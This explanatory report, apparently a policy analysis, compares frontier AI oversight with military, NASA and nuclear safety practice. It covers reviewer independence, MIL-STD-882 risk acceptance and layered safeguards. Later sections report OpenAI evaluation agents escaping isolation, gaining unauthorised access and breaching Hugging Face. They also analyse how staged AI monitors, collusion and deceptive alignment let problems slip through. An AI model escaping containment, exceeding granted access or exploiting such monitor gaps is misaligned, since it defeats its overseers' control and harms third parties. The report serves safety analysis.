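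Other governments are considering broader powers. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed legal access to models, independent verification of safety claims and the power to stop among the gaps in the UK's rules. The UK already has skilled evaluators in its AI Security Institute, but the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute to technical standards, not impose requirements. Australia plans to make independent evaluation compulsory and create a regulator to enforce it, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), but the government has not yet published draft legislation.

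### Inspectors in the plant

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the American proposal from November, models its oversight on defense. The Pentagon stations Defense Contract Management Agency staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built, while AI developers mostly oversee themselves and outside researchers arrive after something has gone wrong. The proposal would put independent examiners inside the developers to check the work against hazard levels and safeguards, which federal agencies would have to set and publish within six months.

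This gives the examiners something to check against, which an auditor working from a company's own policy may lack. The comparison with defense is weaker on the power to stop work. Defense inspectors have leverage because they work for the customer, the Pentagon, which can refuse to accept or pay for a faulty missile. The Pentagon buys only a small share of what AI developers sell, so the examiners would need legal authority in place of that leverage.

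The nuclear and banking models that the proposal also cites show one way to pay for independent review. In both industries, regulators charge companies fees that help fund supervision. A company can't cut the budget of an inspector it dislikes, whereas the shuttle programme in effect could.

### A standards authority run by developers

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

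The companies had first wanted a federal role, but that stalled. According to The Information, as relayed by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

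The authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some thought the federal centre that already tests models lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve its rules. The law also requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The AI authority would start without government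 supervision or legally required membership.

The table applies the four questions to the main AI reviewers, with the Columbia board's recommendation and Boeing's delegated engineers for comparison.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical authority in R7.5-1 | NASA | NASA headquarters | Shuttle hazards, anomalies and waivers | Any departure from a technical requirement |
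| Boeing engineers acting for the FAA, before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | The design, from inside | Approval, in principle |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit, which owns part of OpenAI | Safety information that reaches the boards | A release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Trustees hold no Anthropic shares | Safety plans shared with the board | One kind of decision directly, others by replacing directors |
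| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | Must be disinterested | The report, with few or no redactions | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, as pledged | Presumably the developer | Unclear | What an employee sees | Nothing directly |
| Evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill | Must register with the Commerce Department | Unclear | The developer and its models | Nothing directly, but their report could lead to a court case |
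| Planned Standards Authority | The founding companies | Presumably its members | Undecided | Nothing by law |
| Examiners in the November proposal | Presumably the government | Unclear | Work as it happens | Depends on the penalties Congress sets |

AI reviewers have made their biggest gains since September in access. Few of them can stop anything, and the one with the clearest power over a release is part of the organisation it reviews.

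### Whether rivals can police one another

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in each industry. They argue that similar bodies for AI could use companies' expertise and resources without burdening them excessively. This is a serious advantage because federal testers may be short of both.

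The best-known nuclear example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant and grade it. The chief executives hear how their plants compare with their peers', so a poor grade is embarrassing. It can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's insurer has taken the grades into account when setting them.

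Nuclear utilities accepted review by engineers from other companies because they expected another serious accident at any plant to threaten every reactor in the country. Most were also regional monopolies, so they could show a visiting engineer their mistakes without losing customers to that engineer's employer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also shut a plant down if persuasion failed.

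AI developers have less in common. They compete for the same customers, and a rival's safety problem can be a commercial opportunity. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic with the strongest model on the market. Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination and, ETV Bharat reports, wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the authority's first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that the founders will set standards that keep competitors out. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body with similar aims, doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem and said that companies sometimes create such bodies to answer public concern.

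But the objection is weaker than it was a year ago. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the incidents that followed led governments to consider rules for every frontier developer, including those not involved. After Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development, OpenAI said it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry. Frontier developers now have something like the shared exposure that utilities had after Three Mile Island. This may not last if people forget the incidents. It also gives companies a reason to prevent public scandals in particular, which are not always the most dangerous failures.

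A voluntary authority could probably do some of its planned jobs well. Since 1976, airline pilots have reported their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Pilots trust it partly because NASA doesn't regulate them. AI companies could report near misses to a neutral body on similar terms, since each would learn from the others and reveal little about itself. Accrediting auditors would also help, provided that a company couldn't get an auditor's accreditation revoked over an unwelcome finding.

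A voluntary AI authority would find it hard to stop a member from releasing an unsafe model. If a company had spent a billion dollars on a model and the authority's testers found, a week before release, that it didn't meet the standard, the authority could publish the finding and expel the company, but the company could still release the model. FINRA could bar a broker in a comparable position from the business.

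## Tiered risk acceptance and MIL-STD-882

Reviewers often find dangers that engineers can reduce but can't remove. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Under US military rules, the larger the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

The grading behind those rules comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which American weapon programmes use to find, rate and reduce hazards. According to a history of the standard presented to NDIA, a defense industry association, the first two editions had no risk matrix, and the fourth introduced acceptance levels in 1993. The department amended edition E in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed the amended version as the latest in June 2026.

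### Severity and probability

The standard has four severity categories for accidents. An accident is Catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could hospitalize at least three people, and losses of at least $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that cause at least one lost day of work and losses of at least $100,000. Anything less is Negligible.

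Engineers then estimate how likely the accident is and read the risk level from a matrix.

| Probability level | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
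| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist.

The bands are optional examples, but a programme has to record whatever numerical definitions it uses. It also has to choose what to count, such as flights or years of service. A 1 in 1,000 chance per flight becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 flights, so the same hazard can be rated Occasional or Frequent depending on the unit. The Air Force (2014) let its programme offices add numbers to the probability levels but not change the severity definitions.

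### One hazard, before and after

In an invented example, the Army buys a robot arm that loads shells into a howitzer. The arm could kill a soldier who reaches in at the wrong moment, and engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance of that happening over the arm's life. Under MIL-STD-882, a death is Catastrophic and a 1 in 200 chance is Occasional, so the risk is High.

MIL-STD-882 ranks fixes in much the same order as aerospace designers do: remove the hazard, change the design to make the accident less severe or less likely, add a safety device, add a warning device, and finally use signs, procedures, training or protective gear. Programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard.

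The engineers choose a safety device, a light curtain that cuts the arm's power when something breaks its beams. In tests, it fails to stop the arm 1 time in 50. The chance of a death falls to 1/200 × 1/50, or 1 in 10,000, which is Remote, and the risk drops to Serious. A second curtain that fails equally often, and independently of the first, would lower the chance to 1 in 500,000, but that is still Remote, so the risk would stay Serious.

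Slowing the arm until it could cause nothing worse than a sprained wrist would lower the risk rating more than a curtain would. The worst outcome would then be Marginal, and the risk would be Medium even without a curtain.

### Who has to accept it

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) names the officials who must accept these risks before a programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to them. A programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks go to the acquisition executive of the military service.

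A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. This person comes from the command that will use the weapon, or from the command responsible for the people exposed during a test, and is at a level equivalent to the official accepting the risk. The agreement matters because all three officials who can accept risk belong to the chain that buys the weapon, so none of them is independent of cost and schedule in the way the Columbia board wanted NASA's engineers to be.

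Programme executive officers, the middle tier of risk acceptance, are becoming portfolio acquisition executives. The department announced in November 2025 that it would reorganise programme executive offices under these new executives (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). The Air Force redesignated all its programme executive officers on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no newer edition of the 2020 instruction in June, so the new executives presumably take over the authority to accept Serious risks.

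### Where the matrix misleads

The second light curtain would make the arm 50 times safer without changing its rating. The risk analyst Tony Cox described this problem in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that a matrix can be worse than random at ranking accidents when the worst ones are also the rarest.

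The MIL-STD-882 matrix can assign a higher risk level to the hazard with the smaller expected loss. A 9 in 10,000 chance of losing $9 million has an expected loss of $8,100. The matrix classifies it as Critical and Remote, so the risk is Medium. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $1,000, but it is Marginal and Probable, so the risk is Serious.

A programme can also lower a rating by dividing a hazard into smaller ones. A 2.1 in 1,000 chance of a death is rated High. If three causes each contribute 0.7 in 1,000 to that chance, an analyst who lists them separately gets three Serious risks, and none of them goes to the acquisition executive unless someone adds them up. AI developers also assess their risks separately.

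The top severity category causes the most problems for AI because it starts at one death and has no upper limit. A 1 in 2 million chance of killing a million people is classed as Catastrophic and Improbable, which makes it a Medium risk that a programme manager could accept, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.5. The acquisition executive must accept a 2 in 1,000 chance of killing one person, which has an expected number of deaths 250 times smaller.

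These faults matter less for a howitzer, since its worst accident is unlikely to kill more than its crew and a few people nearby. A rough grade may also be enough to decide who has to sign. An AI developer that copied the matrix would need several more severity categories, as well as probability bands well below one in a million.

### Grading software by its control

The standard treats software differently from hardware. Engineers can measure how often a type of valve fails and apply that rate to other valves of the same type, but most programs are written for one application, so one program's failures are a poor guide to another's. The Department of Defense therefore requires engineers to grade how much control the software has over the hazard. This grade and the severity of the worst outcome determine how thoroughly they must check the software.

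| Control category | What the software does | Minimum checking if the worst outcome is Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the hazard, with no planned way for anything else to detect a problem and intervene safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hazard, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | The same as category 1 |
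| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant protection | The same, without the analysis of code |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard and supplies no safety information | None |

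If a programme skips any of the work required for the first two rows, it must record a High risk. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk, which the acquisition executive must decide on. Missing evidence therefore counts against the software, as it does for AI models under precautionary classification.

An optional appendix grades software defects without using probabilities. If a defect could contribute to a Catastrophic accident, engineers count the independent interlocks or human actions that would still prevent it. The risk is High if none remain, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

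### Would this work for AI agents?

This part of the standard suits AI agents better than the matrix does. A developer can find out which systems an agent can reach, whether a person approves its actions and how quickly someone could stop it, but nobody can reliably estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe. An agent that runs commands on a company's network unsupervised would be in category 1. The same model could be in category 3 if it only drafts commands for an engineer to check and run. A developer would therefore grade each use of a model separately.

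Categories 1 and 2 differ in whether a safeguard has time to work. OpenAI's training run of 20 September appeared to be semi-autonomous (category 2) because it had a monitor and staff could stop it, but stopping it took about two and a half hours. A safeguard that slow doesn't justify category 2 if an agent can do its damage in ten minutes.

The required checks are harder to transfer to AI because analysts can't read a neural network's weights to see what it will do, as they can with ordinary code. A developer that followed the standard would have to record a High risk, a rating that seems fair, for any autonomous agent that could cause a catastrophe, and someone in top leadership would have to accept that risk.

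Defense engineers know about this gap. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the cover letter of a draft replacement, 882F, which the Air Force wrote in January 2021. The letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft included an unfinished AI criticality index. Green also describes 14 checking tasks for AI, from requirements to testing, that a Navy safety engineer developed. Developers apply more or fewer of them depending on how much confidence they need. The Army has explored its own approach, which Mutuel (2024) outlined for its aviation and missile command in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*.

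The replacement for MIL-STD-882E has not appeared. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard but had not yet decided whether to revise it or adopt a non-government one. The amended edition requires programmes to assess hazards from AI and autonomy, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defense acquisition.

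Two differences would remain even with better checks. An agent's category can change while it is running, because the agent can gain access that nobody granted it, as the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face did, while a howitzer's software can't give itself control of another howitzer. The standard also covers only unintentional harm, so it excludes a terrorist using a working model to make a pathogen, one of the main dangers in frontier safety frameworks.

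### Who accepts AI risk

MIL-STD-882 and OpenAI both use the terms High and Critical, but with different meanings. In MIL-STD-882, High is a level of risk and Critical is the second-worst level of severity. OpenAI uses both terms to describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied, and Critical is the higher level.

| Risk or decision | Who accepts it | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
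| Military, High | The service's acquisition executive | Users' representative |
| Military, Serious | Programme executive officer or successor | Users' representative |
| Military, Medium or Low | Programme manager | Nobody |
| OpenAI, High capability | Company leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Nobody, but a board committee oversees the decision and can halt a release |
| OpenAI, Critical capability | The same | The same |
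| Anthropic, most decisions | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Nobody |
| Anthropic, decisions justified mainly by the risk from competitors | The same | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

A model that moves from High to Critical at OpenAI needs safeguards earlier, but the same people decide whether they are good enough. Anthropic has a second tier, but the company's reason for going ahead determines whether it applies, so a very large risk with a different justification could stay in the first tier. Neither company gives a formal say to anyone who represents the people exposed to the risk.

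A company could add tiers with little effort, for example by sending every Critical model to its full board and leaving minor updates to the head of safety. Deciding how large each risk is would be harder.

### From tolerable risk to capability threshold

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on risk itself, such as how much a model may raise the chance of a major cyberattack. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

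To see how this might work, suppose that a government tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model makes a biological attack possible, and that analysts expect 20 groups to attempt one each year. (Both figures are invented.) The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 20 = 1 ÷ 200,000.

The capability threshold would be the level of ability at which the model's help adds that much. If 200 groups tried instead of 20, the limit would be ten times stricter, at 1 in 2 million. Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds therefore does not remove the uncertainty that makes risk thresholds hard to use directly. But an expert on terrorism could at least dispute the figure of 20, whereas a threshold that a model crosses when it can "significantly help" people make a weapon includes no such figure.

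SaferAI, a French nonprofit, added the safeguards to this calculation in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A developer would start from a stated risk tolerance and translate it into pairs of thresholds, one for the danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and one for the controls, such as the share of attacks that a monitor catches. If a model reaches the first threshold, the controls must reach the second to keep the residual risk within the tolerance.

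The robot arm example works the same way. The arm's 1 in 200 chance of killing someone measures the danger, and the light curtain's 49 successful stops out of 50 measure the control. The engineers could multiply the chance of a death by the curtain's failure rate because they knew that a death required a soldier to reach in and the curtain to fail. Combining the two measurements for AI requires a similar model of how the harm would happen, but attackers, unlike soldiers near a light curtain, will adapt to the monitor.

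### One in 270

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as one person's view, applies a risk matrix to AI. Its author used to assess risks for ExxonMobil and now argues for an international ban on superintelligence. The author takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and uses a likelihood of 5–10%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. An ordinary matrix has no cell for an outcome that is both this severe and this likely.

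The essay compares this with risks that people knowingly accept. In a well-run refinery, the largest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. NASA's limit is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, although the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance was higher than 3 in a million.

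The author acknowledges that the survey figure is for the whole field, not for one project in one year. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 5% chance is about 0.26% per year, or 1 in 390, which is slightly below NASA's limit for one mission. The two risks differ in who would die. NASA's limit covers a few astronauts who know the odds and volunteered. With about 8 billion people alive, even Compton's limit amounts to 24,000 expected deaths.

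MIRI's author also complains that no major AI developer has published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk. Developers have since come a little closer. In its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. A weapon programme could use similar words, but it would have to record any numbers behind them.

Even a wide range of risk estimates would help decide who should sign, though an AI developer could reasonably object that any number it gave would be mostly guesswork. If a company's experts can only place a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the decision should go to someone with the authority to accept a risk of 1 in 100. The essay notes that most companies in other industries keep their estimates private. The people who accept the risk can still read them.

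### On whose behalf

MIL-STD-882 sets no maximum level of risk. It defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The legitimacy of accepting a risk therefore depends almost entirely on what entitles that official to accept it. In the Army, Navy and Air Force, the acquisition executive is an assistant secretary nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress funds the programmes and can question the official about them.

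A chief executive's authority comes from the company's directors and shareholders. Customers accept terms of service, but an AI agent could also harm people who never agreed to any, such as patients in a hospital it disables. The company keeps the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Trust exist partly to correct for this, but the public has no say in who runs them.

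The contrast isn't complete, because soldiers don't elect the users' representative and can't easily refuse a weapon. Foreign civilians near a battlefield have even less say, since they can't vote in American elections. According to DeLuca and Vega, the department's 2023 amendment to the standard was part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. Public authority gives the people at risk some way to hold the official to account, but that is much weaker than asking them whether they accept the risk.

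Autonomy makes the developer's position more important. In a guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2026) warns that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety and its risks shifts from the user to the system's designer, developer and tester. Someone who has given an agent a week's work may not be watching when it goes wrong, and so may be unable to intervene as a driver can by braking.

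Private managers in other industries also accept risks for the public. People who live beside a refinery, for example, rarely get to approve its safety plan. But in the industries that Özcan compared with AI, a government agency commonly sets the limit on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung likewise think regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds for AI. If regulators set the thresholds, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic could still sign off on individual models, but they would no longer decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

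## Redundancy and layered safeguards

Anyone who accepts a risk relies on the safeguards that made it small enough to accept. In the howitzer example, the second light curtain helped only because its failures were independent of the first's. If mud covered both at once, the second would add no protection.

AI developers face the same problem when they stack safeguards against one danger. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* names aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as its models for layering defenses so that an incident occurs only if all of them fail. How much safety the extra layers add depends on how often the layers fail together.

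### Spare units and different barriers

Redundancy means having more units than a job needs, such as two pumps where one would be enough. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep doing the job after something fails. Redundancy is the usual way to achieve it, but it does not protect against a failure that affects every unit, such as a leak in the tank that supplies both pumps.

Defense in depth places different barriers between a hazard and one kind of harm. A nuclear plant has systems to keep its fuel from overheating, a building to contain the radiation if those systems fail, and plans for evacuating people nearby. The US nuclear regulator wants these layers to be independent, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends this definition to AI developers.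 Most AI safeguards belong in this category because they are different barriers, such as a filter on dangerous questions and a sandbox, rather than copies of the same one.

### NASA's rule for crewed vehicles

NASA calls fault tolerance in crewed spacecraft "failure tolerance." In 1998, it required every system essential to the crew's safety to tolerate two faults, or one where two was impractical. NASA rewrote the rule in 2003 so that no two failures could kill or permanently disable anyone, and in 2008 it lowered the minimum to one. The current technical standard (NASA, 2023) keeps that minimum for catastrophic events. Engineers use the design and safety analysis to decide whether a system needs more, and whether its backups should be similar or dissimilar.

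The lower minimum may weaken protection for some systems. But under a rule that only counts failures, an identical spare counts as much as a separately designed one, even though the identical spare has all the same flaws as the original.

Failure tolerance also doesn't suit every hazard. NASA makes exceptions for radiation, micrometeoroids, and failures of pressure vessels or the structure, among others. A spacecraft can't carry a spare hull, so engineers rely on measures such as safety margins, and the technical authorities must approve that approach.

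The space shuttle had backups for both hardware failures and software errors. It carried five identical flight computers, and during launch and landing four of them ran the same software and compared results. If one computer broke, the other three could outvote it. But a programming mistake would have been in all four, so the fifth computer ran simpler software written by a different company. The crew could switch to it at the press of a button, though no crew ever had to in flight. The backup also delayed the first shuttle launch by two days in April 1981, because a timing error kept the fifth computer from synchronising with the others.

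### One cause, several failures

The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. On 19 July 1989, the fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst, and the fragments disabled all three systems. The pilots steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people aboard, 112 died.

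This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. A more recent case involved software. When a China Airlines A330 touched down in Taipei in 2020, all three of its primary flight computers shut down at almost the same time, although each had a second unit checking its output. The aircraft stopped just short of the end of the runway.

*Safety expertise matters more than you might think* (Graydon, 2023), a talk by a NASA safety researcher, describes how aircraft engineers look for causes that could make redundant systems fail together. They ask what an event such as a burst engine could damage. They divide the aircraft into zones and check what sits close together in each. They also look for shared origins, such as a software library used by supposedly separate computers. The checklists for these searches come largely from past accidents, so they are weakest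 on failures nobody has seen yet.

Safeguards of different kinds can also fail from a single cause. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, leaving a low-voltage switch as the only working safeguard. Ee and colleagues cite the accident as a warning against relying on only a few layers, but it also shows that one accident can defeat most of the layers in a system that has several.

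### One in a million, or one in a thousand

Suppose that three layers each miss 1% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, the share of cases that gets past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three layers. That happens in 0.1% of cases. The other 0.9% of misses in each layer are still independent, so the total is

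0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.001, or one in a thousand.

A modest overlap makes the system miss a thousand times as many cases. The table shows the same calculation for different numbers of layers, each missing 1% of cases.

| Layers | No misses share a cause | 1% of misses share a cause | 10% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 925 |
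| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

In the last column, a fourth layer barely reduces the total risk. Halving the overlap would halve that risk, so a developer in that position should look for the shared cause before adding another safeguard.

### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers once hoped that software written by separate teams would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

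Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer about 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, so their programs failed together even though the students hadn't copied each other.

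The participants were students and the program was small, so the tenfold figure may not carry over to other software. Separate versions still had some value, since most failures affected only one program. But the experiment undermined the practice of multiplying failure rates together without checking that the failures are independent.

Aviation hasn't settled how far to go in guarding against design errors. Its rules require that no single failure be catastrophic. According to Graydon, some engineers think this covers a single design error too, which would call for measures such as dissimilar backups. Others think dissimilar designs aren't always required or even helpful. Much of the evidence is limited, and companies keep a lot of it private.

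### The layers around a frontier model

OpenAI's November 2026 post on managing frontier risk describes four layers, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) sets out in detail:

- alignment, or training the model to behave as its developers intend;
- security and isolation, which limit the files, tools and networks it can reach;
- blocking safeguards, which judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones;
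- monitoring, which looks for abnormal behaviour so that staff can investigate and intervene.

OpenAI also limits who can use some abilities. It offers its strongest cyber defense and life sciences tools only to people it has vetted.

The company doesn't rely on every layer equally at every stage.

| Stage | Where the model is | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated training and test environments | Isolation and monitoring |
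| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Available to people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

During research, OpenAI runs each job in a sandbox with few privileges, uses a virtual machine to separate the job from the host computer, and disconnects the whole cluster from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then try to break out, which tests the isolation against a hazard similar to the one it has to contain.

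Internal deployment greatly increases risk because the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment first. It also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model tends to behave. After release, investigators can compare activity across several accounts, which may reveal misuse that no single conversation would.

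Removing network isolation first makes sense, since a model that can't reach anything isn't much use. But this removes the barrier least like the others. A network boundary doesn't depend on anybody's judgment of what a model intends, whereas alignment, classifiers and AI monitors all rely on training. The remaining layers are therefore probably more likely to share weaknesses.

### Layers that filter each other

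Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three stages within the monitoring system. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can examine the full record and decide whether to involve a person.

Several stages don't necessarily provide several chances to catch the same problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* described the August version, in which the probes inspected every fragment of text that a model produced and passed possible concerns to automated investigators. If later stages see only what earlier ones pass on, a problem has to be noticed every time. Three stages that each recognise 90% of real problems would then catch

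0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, or 73%,

whereas three independent monitors that each saw everything would catch 99.9%. (The 90% is invented.) A filter in stages saves money and spares staff from false alarms, which is a good reason to use one, but it isn't redundancy. OpenAI can find some of what the probes miss in other ways, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of internal traffic among its checks on the system.

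### Do AI safety methods fail together?

Researchers have only begun to study whether AI safeguards would fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) assesses which of seven conditions could make each of seven safety methods fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and collusion between AI systems.

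Three of the methods fit easily into how developers already train models: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai concluded that these share almost all their failure conditions. For example, all three could fail if a model learns early in training to deceive, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Stacking them would therefore add much less safety than one might expect from three layers.

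Some other pairs looked better, such as AI debate and representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, which might expose a deceptive model but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal patterns that correspond to traits such as honesty. It avoids the risk of collusion between debaters, but a deceptive model might fool it. Together the two could cover nearly all the conditions, but both depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. Six of the seven methods have that weakness.

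The paper offers reasoned judgments rather than experimental results and describes itself as highly exploratory. Its table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text warns that the method may be prone to both. The paper also leaves out monitoring and evaluation, so it can't show whether a monitor would fail in the same cases as the model's training.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. This is a reason to doubt that one AI model checking another counts as an independent layer, although answering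 test questions is different from spotting sabotage. No frontier developer appears to have published how often its own safeguards miss the same cases.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The clearest example of AI safety layers failing together began inside an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. The models had no guardrails, as Transformer reported at the time in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Evaluators often remove guardrails because they can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. With that layer missing from the start, the evaluation depended heavily on isolation.

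The isolation was meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, and it failed to do either. 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's account of 26 August, reports that the same shared internal service was involved in both failures. Two barriers that would have looked separate on a diagram therefore had a common cause of failure, much like hydraulic lines that run past the same engine.

The agents then combined several weaknesses at two companies, including previously unknown software flaws and login details that had leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). They broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The main participant was a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

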